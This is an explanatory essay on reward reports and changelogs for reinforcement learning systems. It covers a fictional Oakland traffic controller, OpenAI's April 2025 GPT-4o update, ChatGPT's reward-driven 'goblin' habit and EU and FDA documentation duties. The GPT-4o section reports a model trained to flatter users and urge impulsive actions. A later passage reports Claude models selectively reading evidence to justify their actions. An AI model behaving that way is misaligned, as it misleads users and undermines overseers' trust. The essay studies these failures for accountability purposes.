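The changelog reads "N/A (v1)", but the same report describes the system's development from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, which learned without human data, and then to MuZero, which learned without being given the rules. Each step changed what the program learned from, so the changelog could have had at least two entries.

These omissions do little harm in a board game, because MuZero plays real moves and the real result corrects its model. They would matter much more if a model generated the training environment itself. There might be no fixed rules to check the environment against, success in training would be weaker evidence of success elsewhere, and the environment could change whenever someone updated that model. A designer who gave MuZero's three answers for such an environment would leave out most of what a reader needed to know.

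### How much can outsiders fill in?

In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Lambert writes that many influential systems sit inside lightly regulated private companies, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public." The three reports on real systems are a small test of how well the public can carry it:

| Field | MovieLens | BlenderBot 3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement details | How users enter ratings, with likely biases | Blank | Two sentences |
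| Limitations | Short horizon, late ratings | Mostly a quotation from Meta's researchers | Blank |
| Engineering tricks | How the site handles new users | Blank | "Not documented" |
| Evaluation validity | Two sentences | Two critical paragraphs | Blank |
| Reporting cadence | With each major update | No public retraining schedule | No updates expected |

The MovieLens report is the best of the four because the researchers who run the site had published a detailed history of it. Some of the gaps in the MuZero report were avoidable. Gilbert and colleagues describe MuZero's data flow as poorly documented, but Schrittwieser and colleagues had published pseudocode and explained that training drew on the most recent million board games, played by a network that they refreshed every 1,000 training steps. The report also gives the reward as win rate and Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.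 In the board games, the reward was −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, draw or win, and Schrittwieser and colleagues used Elo ratings to compare MuZero with AlphaZero. Anyone who reads "not documented" in an outsider's report can't tell whether the developer kept the information private or the writer missed it.

Reports written with the developer's help can also contain mistakes. The BlenderBot report lists five modules for the chatbot, including "Question Answering" and "Task-Oriented Dialogue". *BlenderBot 3* uses these names as headings for groups of training datasets. The actual modules do jobs such as deciding whether to search the web, and a single language model does nearly all of these jobs.

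On this evidence, a careful outsider working from a good technical paper can complete most of the implementation part and much of the evaluation part. Outsiders may even judge the validity of the evaluations better than developers do, since they have less reason to defend the tests. The goals and the maintenance plan are harder for outsiders to complete. Gilbert and colleagues wanted to know which outputs would make Meta take BlenderBot 3 offline, and who could veto its operation. Only Meta could have answered, and the answers would have been most useful before the chatbot's release.

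## The changelog: when a report is revised and what an entry says

The last part of the template, system maintenance, has three fields. The *reporting cadence* is how often the designers plan to return to the report, with their reason. An *update trigger* is an event or threshold that requires a revision between scheduled reviews. Gilbert and colleagues suggest, for example, a metric that crosses a safety limit, or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to require it. The *changelog* is the dated list of revisions. Each entry should explain what prompted the change and what the designers have learned since the previous version.

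The makers of the video app might revisit their report every three months, and sooner if more than 5 percent of viewers in a weekly survey say they regret what they watched. If the figure reached 7 percent and the team cut the weight on watch time, the entry would give the date, the survey figure, the old and new weights, and the expectation that turned out to be wrong. If the team left the reward unchanged, the changelog should still record that decision and the reason for it.

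Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between reward reports and other machine learning documentation, because each entry changes how a reader should understand the earlier reports. They write that the other parts of the template cover how a system learns from data, while the maintenance section tracks how organizations learn to oversee it. This slightly overstates the difference, since FactSheets also kept every old version and recorded what triggered each retraining. The changelog goes further by tying each revision to the reasoning in earlier reports.

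Their MovieLens changelog, the only one of the four with a real history, mostly falls short of that. It has 13 entries from August 1997 to March 2015, and most list what changed but not why. In November 2014, for instance, the site stopped requiring new users to rate at least 15 films before they received recommendations. The reason, given elsewhere in the report, is that the task took users 6.8 minutes on average and 12.6 percent never finished it.

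### The reward in the traffic example

The fullest changelog is for the invented deployment. Project Flow is a real simulation testbed for self-driving cars. Gilbert and colleagues imagined that its developers had trained a controller for the exit from State Route 24 onto Telegraph Avenue in Oakland, and that the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) had deployed and managed it. Self-driving cars subscribe to the controller as they enter the zone. It receives each car's speed and lane, and the speed and distance of the vehicles in front and behind. It recommends an acceleration, which the car's own software doesn't have to follow exactly. The aim is to keep the few subscribed cars steady enough to smooth the traffic around them.

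At each step of 0.2 seconds, the controller earns this reward in the training simulation:

r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × Σ max(h_min − hᵢ, 0)

Here v_des is the desired speed, 25 meters per second (about 55 miles per hour), and v is the actual speed of all the traffic. The *headway* hᵢ is the gap in seconds between subscribed car i and the vehicle ahead. A car loses points only when its headway is below h_min, which is 1 second (the original formula calls this h_max). The factor α, set at 0.1, scales that penalty. The constant at the start rewards the controller for every step the simulation runs. A collision ends the run early, so the controller misses the points it would have earned in the remaining steps.

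Suppose the traffic moves at 20 meters per second and three subscribed cars have headways of 0.5, 0.8 and 2 seconds:

25 − |25 − 20| − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0) = 25 − 5 − 0.07 = 19.93

Speed affects the reward far more than spacing does. Following half a second behind the next vehicle reduces the reward by 0.05 points, the same as a slowdown of about a tenth of a mile per hour.

The formula does not protect diesel vehicles. The headway term covers only the subscribed cars, and speed enters as a single average for all vehicles. Suppose v is the average speed of 100 vehicles, ten of them diesel trucks. If all of them drive at 20 meters per second, the two speed terms come to 20. If the 90 cars drive at 21 and the trucks at 11, the average is still 20 and the controller receives the same reward. If the truck drivers then give up on the exit, the average rises to 21, and so does the reward.

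The rest of the report offers diesel drivers little more. The six original oversight metrics, such as throughput (vehicles per hour) and average speed, also combine all vehicles. The longest time any vehicle spends in the zone might reveal a delayed truck, but not one that took another route. The performance standard is the average traffic condition before the system was introduced. Gilbert and colleagues do list "heavy vehicles with atypical acceleration profiles" under stakeholders, as road users who may get unequal access. No changelog entry mentions adding that warning, so it may date from the first draft. If so, the designers foresaw the risk but did not include a metric for it.

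### Six entries in eight months

| Entry | Date | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1 | 8 October 2020 | First draft, based on simulation | – |
| v0.2 | 1 January 2021 | Trial on the real freeway | Meetings and retraining every six weeks |
| v0.3 | 14 February 2021 | Worse results than in simulation | Simulated stretch of road raised from 500 to 800 meters |
| v0.4 | 1 April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the controller affects diesel vehicles | Two oversight metrics for diesel vehicles |
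| v0.5 | 15 May 2021 | Regular meeting | Nothing |
| v0.6 | 12 June 2021 | Residents' complaints | A task force, and two new groups under stakeholders |

Caltrans and the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley jointly chose the six-week interval to suit the two cities' policy priorities. That pace works for public agencies but would be far too slow for training in which models keep writing new environments.

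The February entry is the most convincing. The engineers compared the controller's reward on the real freeway with the simulation's prediction, found that the real reward was lower, and began a technical review. They considered whether the simulated human drivers behaved unrealistically or the simulated road was too short for stop-and-go waves to form. They judged from 2019 traffic data that the simulated drivers were representative, so they lengthened the road. Anyone who later doubts the change can see in the entry which explanation they rejected and on what evidence.

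The agencies had no such prediction for diesel vehicles. In April, Caltrans reported "behavior throttling" around them, a phrase that Gilbert and colleagues don't define but that seems to mean holding them back. The agencies added diesel throughput and diesel congestion to the oversight metrics but left the reward unchanged because they had seen no increase in accidents or driver complaints. In May, both figures had fallen significantly. When congestion and throughput fall together, the trucks are probably going somewhere else. The agencies discussed the figures and changed nothing. Four weeks later, the cities called an emergency meeting because residents were complaining about diesel vehicles, noise and some extra pollution on streets around Emeryville, the next town to the west.

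The report's triggers should have forced a decision in May. A "significant" shift in an oversight metric can require a new report, and the May entry calls the decline "significant." But Caltrans decides whether to use this trigger, and the agencies had apparently never set a numerical threshold. Requiring a written decision about the reward whenever diesel throughput fell by 10 percent or more would have made it harder to delay. The other triggers include collisions, security breaches, new city ordinances and staff changes, but not complaints from the public. Emeryville also did not take part in the regular meetings, where only Oakland and Berkeley could contest how the system performed.

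In June the changelog did help to explain what had happened. Caltrans officials read the earlier entries and connected the trucks residents had complained about with the throttling reported in April. They also saw from the April entry that their reason for waiting had been too narrow, because they had looked for complaints from drivers and the complaints came from people who lived nearby. They gave the task force two more regular meetings to recommend changes. At the usual interval, the second would fall in early August, four months after the first warning. Until then, retraining would continue after each meeting with the same reward.

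The report also contains four mistakes that would mislead a real reader. Gilbert and colleagues give a training episode as one hour, or 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but an hour has 18,000 such steps, and 1,800 last six minutes. Under known failure modes, they date the diesel finding to v0.3, but the changelog has it in v0.4. They also write in that section that the controller increased diesel congestion, whereas the v0.5 entry records a decline. The worst mistake is that the list of oversight metrics in v0.6 still lacks the two diesel metrics that the agencies agreed to add in v0.4, because someone who reads only the changelog would think they were on the list. Checking each entry against the field it is meant to change would take a few minutes.

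### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed in 2025, when OpenAI changed the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the change made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

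OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they expected, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

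During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

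A signal can lose influence even when nobody touches it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.4 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the honest answer wins. If the developer adds the votes at half weight, the totals become:

Honest: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.00

Flattering: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05

Training now favors flattery, although the primary signal and its weight are unchanged. So a changelog entry that reads "added user votes" would be accurate but not very informative without the weights, which neither of OpenAI's accounts includes.

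Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. The company weighed these results against the testers' concerns and released the new version, which it later called "the wrong call".

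The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to OpenAI, such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model to win thumbs-up votes, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. In reward-report terms, user votes had become a performance metric, but OpenAI still relied on them as if they were an oversight metric.

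### Which field would have caught it?

The most useful field would probably have been *known failure modes*. OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk of sycophancy, so an honest entry would have listed it and might have explained that the primary reward signal kept it in check. Anyone proposing a new signal would then have had to explain why the primary signal would still do so. This argument relies partly on hindsight, because OpenAI described the primary signal's role only after the rollback, and its staff may not have understood that role beforehand.

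A separate list of oversight metrics would also have helped. If the designers had listed user votes under performance, they would have had to find something else to list under oversight, and it would have been easier to see that they had no measure of sycophancy. Under *evaluation validity*, they could have written that A/B tests show what users like in the short term.

A trigger would have made less difference. The expert testers fit Gilbert and colleagues' example of a group that can demand an audit, and a rule giving them that power would have required a formal review of their concerns. But OpenAI's managers had already considered those concerns and decided to launch. The managers would have had to record their reason in an entry, perhaps that users in the test liked the model. Unless the testers could also block the release, the managers could still have launched on the same day.

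OpenAI's promised changes went further on this point. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its checks and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. In the earlier post, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when it collected and used feedback.

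When the update came out, the technology news site The Decoder remarked that there was no official changelog. Users had read that the update improved memory and skill in science and mathematics, and would guide conversations toward "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already conceding that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters people. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had lacked enough information. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but did not promise to publish changes to its reward signals or their weights.

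Later entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* vary in how much they explain. One from February 2026, for an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, describes more measured answers but gives no cause or limitation. A better entry from that month covers how long GPT-5.2 thinks before it answers. OpenAI shortened that time on 10 January because users preferred faster responses, accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and restored that setting on 4 February. This entry is close to what the reward report template requires because it includes a date, a change, a reason, a mistake and a correction, although it concerns a product setting and not a reward.

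### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much odder habit, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin", to a particular reward. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include the two words in their check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but neither word seemed common enough to worry about.

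Creature words returned in greater numbers with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was available at the time, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators then compared training answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the words.

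Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only with it. As the words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI explains this as a loop. Playful answers earn a higher reward, some of them contain goblins, and the model produces more goblins. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

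OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so its developers had to suppress the habit with an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, outsiders found that instruction, which appeared twice, in the published prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI published its explanation later that week.

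A changelog that recorded each reward, its start date and its purpose would have given the November investigators a list of rewards to check. It might also have slowed them down at first, since an entry stating that the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality would have seemed to rule it out as a cause elsewhere. A November entry recording the 175 percent rise, the decision to do nothing and an instruction to check again before the next training run might have prevented the problem in GPT-5.5, but someone would have had to consider the goblins worth recording.

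### Noticing a problem and explaining it

A changelog can help people explain a behavior they have already noticed and, with a firm trigger, can force them to decide what to do. It can't detect the behavior, so somebody has to be measuring the right quantity. In another case from OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The new version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring, which already counted content flags, found an increase in them. Monitoring could not have caught the April update in the same way unless somebody had first built a measure of flattery.

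Gilbert and two co-authors concede in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that reward reports fall short of tracking performance on key metrics over time. They propose to sort continuous user feedback by standard measures and use the results in regular revisions. They base the proposal on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a benchmark that tests many models under the same conditions for accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. None of these measures is aimed at sycophancy. User feedback would also have been a poor guide to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, because many people liked the answers.

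Developers may also notice a behavior and fail to find its cause. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions. Its researchers examined training data and production models as far back as the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. The behavior appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Goblins had been easier to trace because investigators could search for the word and compare the scores of answers with and without it. A complete list of reward changes might not have included any one entry that explained the biased reasoning.

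## Whether such records are kept: adoption, law and evidence

No developer appears to have published a reward report for its own system. The people who proposed the format wrote the four completed examples in the conference paper, with help from Soham Mehta and Meta's team on the BlenderBot 3 example.

Gilbert and colleagues had planned for many more reports. They pointed readers to a public GitHub repository where they said they were building reports with contributions from the community. The organizers of the 2022 workshop hoped to leave with a rich set of examples and a list of refinements, according to their announcement, Reward Reports' *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* (2022). The revised paper came out nine months later with one new example, which was the proposers' own.

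The documentation lesson in Hugging Face's deep reinforcement learning course repeated the invitation and described a slightly different changelog from the template's. This changelog records designers' changes to training parameters and data, along with what users have noticed, such as harmful behavior or unexpected answers. Such a log would have helped with ChatGPT's overuse of words like "goblin", since users were complaining about its overfamiliar tone about four months before OpenAI found the cause.

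In January 2026 the Reward Reports website was out of date. Its team page still said that Lambert would join DeepMind's robotics group for the summer of 2021, and the site was still advertising for an intern. This is weak evidence against the idea of reward reports, because academic projects often fade when their authors change jobs, but it is stronger evidence against relying on volunteers to keep the reports current. An old model card still describes the model it was written for, but a reward report loses its main advantage over a model card if nobody revises it.

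### Three branches of law

The white paper's authors had expected pressure to come from the law. They matched each kind of feedback with a risk and with a branch of law that could deal with it:

| Feedback | Risk | Branch of law | Example standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Regulatory capture | Antitrust | Rule of reason, infrastructural regulation |
| Behavior | Reward hacking | Liability | Foreseeability, product liability |
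| Exogenous | Goodhart's law | Administrative law | Interoperability, state action doctrine |

Inappropriate flow, the fourth risk in their typology, has no row. It concerns personal information, so privacy law would have been the obvious match.

Under the *rule of reason* in antitrust law, a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Gilbert and colleagues want a reward report to include the specifications that the designers rejected, so that an outsider can ask whether a less harmful one was available. For example, a company's self-driving cars might close gaps so tightly that other companies' vehicles can't merge. If the report lists a rejected reward that left the gaps open but made trips two minutes longer, the court has a concrete alternative to consider. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that a fleet covering enough of a city could become a *common carrier*,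 a business with a duty to serve everyone on fair and equal terms. A third party might then set or oversee its performance targets. The white paper does not specify how much of a city would be enough.

Under *strict liability*, a producer pays for harm even if nobody intended or foresaw it. Under *negligence*, a claimant has to show that the producer acted irresponsibly in light of a harm it could have foreseen and prevented. That is hard to show for a learned behavior that nobody wrote down, and Gilbert and colleagues propose reward reports as "design receipts" that would make it easier. In their example, a vehicle fleet learns to game the traffic signals in a residential neighborhood. The designers may be at fault if they left the behavior out of later reports, the city's planners if they read about the risk and allowed the fleet anyway, and the fleet's managers if they hid the report.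 A dated series of reports would help a court decide among them.

These records would also give a company's lawyers a reason to object. A designer who writes that the fleet may learn to exploit traffic signals gives a claimant evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The white paper treats this as a benefit, noting that greater transparency could shift the burden of liability onto the producer. That may well be good for the public, but the producer has to write the report, and under a negligence rule it may be safer writing a vague one. Silence isn't always safe, because a company can also be negligent for failing to look for a well-known risk, but that argument is much stronger where courts already expect the record to exist.

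Administrative law requires public agencies to give reasons for their decisions. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues imagine a learned system that recommends to officials which businesses to close during an epidemic. The officials don't know what technical choices went into the system, and its vendor lacks their judgment about individual cases. A reward report would record what the officials asked for, which public infrastructure the designers relied on, and who was responsible for what. Gilbert and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who want courts to hold some privately built systems to the constitutional limits that bind the government. Courts would ask whether the vendor was doing a job that traditionally belongs to the state, whether the state pushed it to act, and how closely the two had worked together.

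This branch best fits the invented traffic controller in Oakland, because a state department ran it. The April entry in its changelog records the agencies' reason for not changing the reward, so a resident of Emeryville could have challenged that reason directly.

The white paper's long-term goal is certification, in which an authority would approve a system for use in one domain, such as traffic, with a standardized reward report as part of the procedure. As a first step, Gilbert and colleagues suggest adding reward reports to assessments that agencies already carry out, and to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They describe the antitrust tests as possible "once Reward Reports are widely available". The other legal uses also depend on reports being widely available, and companies had little reason to write the first ones voluntarily.

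### What environmental impact statements got right and wrong

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, by Mehta, Anderson Rogers and Gilbert, looks at environmental regulation, an older field where the law did require such documents. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to write an *environmental impact statement* before major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies also had to respond to every public comment, even one outside the scope of the project. This opened up decisions that agencies had previously made in private.

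The statements also had a serious weakness. Officials assessed projects piece by piece and rarely considered the cumulative effect. The statements tended to justify a project's impacts instead of holding anyone accountable for them. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert think AI documentation has inherited this weakness but not the duty to answer the public.

They apply the lesson to three kinds of document. Model cards are too narrow, because a card for each classifier inside BlenderBot 3 would not explain how the parts behave together. Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is too general. The completed example they examined, for a tool that assesses employee reviews, opened with yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" and left no room to elaborate. China requires companies to file written answers about their algorithms, including a section on risk and its prevention.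 But when Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network, they found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents.

A law that requires explanations can therefore still produce empty ones. Reward reports in particular could have the same problem because, like the Chinese filing, they ask for free-text answers about design and risk. Developers can answer a question like "What is the goal of reinforcement?" just as evasively unless a reader can send the answer back.

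Public comments also create a problem of scale. The comments on a 1977 impact statement for an oil storage site in Texas, with the agency's responses, took up fifteen pages. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many in minutes. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert propose sorting user feedback by standard measures, which they compare to the score the US Environmental Protection Agency uses to decide which polluted sites qualify for long-term cleanup. This would make the volume manageable, but it would drop the requirement to answer comments, which was the part of impact statements that worked best, because a program could count a complaint toward a toxicity score without anyone responding to it.

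### Legal duties with similar content

Lawmakers have since created several duties that overlap with a reward report, though none uses that name. In the conference paper, Gilbert and colleagues criticized governance frameworks, including the draft EU law on AI, for often assuming that systems are static and need documentation only after the fact. That criticism largely does not apply to the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024.

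Annex IV of the Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation. The provider must explain the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It must also justify its choice of performance metrics, describe relevant changes over the system's lifecycle and include a plan for monitoring the system after release. The provider must prepare the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Together, these requirements cover the optimization, implementation, evaluation and maintenance parts of a reward report fairly well.

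High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in road traffic management. A European version of the Oakland controller might qualify, while a film recommender like MovieLens would not. Providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. An amendment moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

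Annex XI covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The provider must again record what the model is designed to optimize for, along with the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, so the public can't check what companies have recorded.

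Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain the most significant criteria behind their recommendations in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must also give the reasons for the relative importance of each criterion and describe any options users have for changing the criteria.

A truthful statement of this kind can hide a large change. A platform that used the MovieLens formula, which weights predicted rating at 0.9 and popularity at 0.1, could write, "We recommend films mainly by how much we expect you to like them, and also by how popular they are." If its engineers changed the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, popularity could offset a gap in predicted-rating rank of up to about 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7), compared with about 0.11 before. The recommendations would look quite different, but the sentence would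 still be true. A changelog entry would have to give both sets of weights and a reason for the change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to medical devices that contain AI in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device, but a law passed in December 2022 lets it submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

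The maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its FDA plan would specify in advance what data it will use, which test the new version must pass and what happens if that version fails. The plan works like the update triggers in a reward report, but it has legal force. The triggers set when the designer should reopen the report, whereas the plan sets how much the manufacturer can change the program before the FDA must review it again.

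| Duty | Who writes it | What it records about objectives | What it records about changes | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | What the system optimizes for, and why | Relevant changes over the lifecycle | Authorities |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | What the model optimizes for, and why | Current version only, kept up to date | AI Office and authorities, on request |
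| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms with recommenders | Main criteria and their relative importance | No history | Users |
| FDA change control plan | Device makers who want to update without a new review | Intended use and performance | Future changes and the tests they must pass | FDA reviewers |

None of the four gives the public a dated history of a system's objectives. The EU rules come closest in content, but the answers go only to the authorities. Article 27 disclosures are public but contain very little detail.

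### What developers fill in and what they publish

Research on AI documentation has concentrated on designing forms. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviews 39 proposals for documenting AI, published between 2018 and 2023 and found by searching an academic database and the citations of the papers it returned. Of the proposed forms, 41 percent cover data, 37 percent cover models and only 19 percent cover whole systems. Developers make up 61 percent of the intended audience, and end users 11 percent. People have to complete 78 percent of the forms entirely by hand, and software can fill in 7 percent with little or no human help.

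Those figures describe what researchers proposed, not what companies did. In the largest study of practice, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and higher weekly downloads.

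The neglected sections matter here because, like most of a reward report, they require judgment. A developer can copy training settings from a file but has to think about limitations. The download result is mildly encouraging, but it applies to people who share models and want others to use them. It offers less encouragement for company chatbots, since people don't choose those for their reward reports.

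The large developers are less open than these volunteers. In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall comes from changes to the indicators and the addition of companies, including xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. A reward report should track use and effects after release.

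Some developers publish nearly everything. In November 2025, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its Olmo 3 language models along with the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the models from each stage of training. Outsiders can read the problems used in reinforcement learning and the programs that scored the answers. Lambert, who co-proposed reward reports, worked on the release.

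Olmo 3's published code covers most of the implementation part of the template better than a report could, because readers can rerun it. It covers the parts about people and upkeep much less well, because a scoring program doesn't show which groups its designers considered and left out, or what evidence would persuade them to withdraw a reward. Published code has a version history that shows exactly when a line changed, but it shows why only if the programmer recorded the reason.

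Engineers who train language models have begun to recommend keeping something close to a private changelog. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats rubrics, prompts, thresholds and rules for combining scores as parts of the reward function, and advises developers to document and version all of them together with the reward model. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the total reward and its components for every *rollout*, or complete attempt at a task. The log also includes the versions of the reward code and of the parser, which extracts an answer from the model's text.

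Recording each reward component separately helps engineers see why the total changed. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.5 for searching the web first, and its average reward climbs from 0.9 to 1.2. The total alone doesn't show whether the model answers better or has learned to run pointless searches. If the engineers then change the search bonus, they can rescore the old attempts without retraining, as long as they know which version of the reward produced each score. *What Broke & Why* also advises engineers to track measures that the reward should not affect, in other words oversight metrics.

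### Why so few people write them

The most obvious explanation is the effort involved, though that can't be the whole explanation. Arnold and colleagues attribute developers' reluctance to use documentation forms to the tedium of gathering information and a belief that the forms don't achieve much. A reward report takes more work than most forms, because its 26 fields need answers from engineers, managers and sometimes lawyers, and it is never finished. But large AI companies already publish long reports on the capabilities and risks of new models, and medical device makers accept much heavier paperwork. Effort is a better explanation for small teams, and for why a report might go out of date after the first version.

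Secrecy is another obstacle, because a company that has spent months finding a good mixture of rewards won't want to give it to competitors. In 2023, Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers to give researchers access to their reward models. In Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, he suggests that the companies may not have done so because they expect nobody to use the access, or because they fear it would help rivals reproduce their models.

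He replies that companies would gain from outside testing, which could find weaknesses in the reward model before they reached users. He also thinks less intellectual property is at stake than it seems, because other developers were already training on answers from GPT-4 and Claude. Companies could fairly answer that handing over the function that shaped a model's answers is different from having those answers copied.

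A reward report needs less access than that, however. A company could name each reward signal, give its purpose and record when it changed, without releasing the model that computes it. Some detail would still have to stay private, and that is a real loss. In the GPT-4o case, the important detail was the relative weight of users' votes, which is also the number a competitor would most like to know. The arrangement in Annex XI, where an authority receives full answers and keeps them confidential, handles this better than publication would.

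The Olmo 3 release does not appear to include a reward report, even though one of the format's inventors was on the team. Secrecy does not explain this case either, because Ai2 had nothing to hide. Open developers may reasonably feel that the code and a technical paper are enough.

Liability may matter more than either for commercial systems, since a written warning helps a claimant. Lambert argues that opening reward models would instead remove "substantial liability" because users would no longer have to take the companies' word. That seems optimistic, because even if openness improved a company's reputation, a court could still use whatever the company disclosed. A regulator can encourage disclosure by giving something in return, as the FDA does when it lets a manufacturer skip a new review. The reward reports proposal offered companies nothing similar, and certification, which might have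 done so, remained a long-term goal.

The explanation that fits the most cases is that reward reports have no particular reader. Device makers write change control plans for an FDA reviewer who can refuse them. People who share models write cards for potential users, and Hugging Face displays the card on the model's page. The proposal for reward reports named regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups as their audience, but none of these had asked for the reports, and a company would lose nothing by not sending one. These are only a few comparisons, and the cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that finding an institution that wants the information would increase uptake more than rewording the template.

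An engineer trying to find out why a model has started behaving oddly wants to know which reward changed, when, and which version of the scoring code was running. The advice to log reward versions comes from this need, and the practice may spread without any law. But an engineer looking for a bug has little use for a list of stakeholders, a promise to review the goal in six months, or the name of someone outside the company who can demand an audit. Those fields will probably stay empty until somebody with authority asks for them.

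## How models generate training environments and rewards

People usually write the reward code for reinforcement learning, but in several systems from 2025 and 2026, a model writes the reward, the environment or both. The main reason is a shortage of training environments. An agent that learns to use software by trial and error needs thousands of attempts in many different programs. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many real services have no public interface for such an agent, and that researchers have built few substitutes by hand. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has only three environments: an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

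### Three kinds of environment and three kinds of reward

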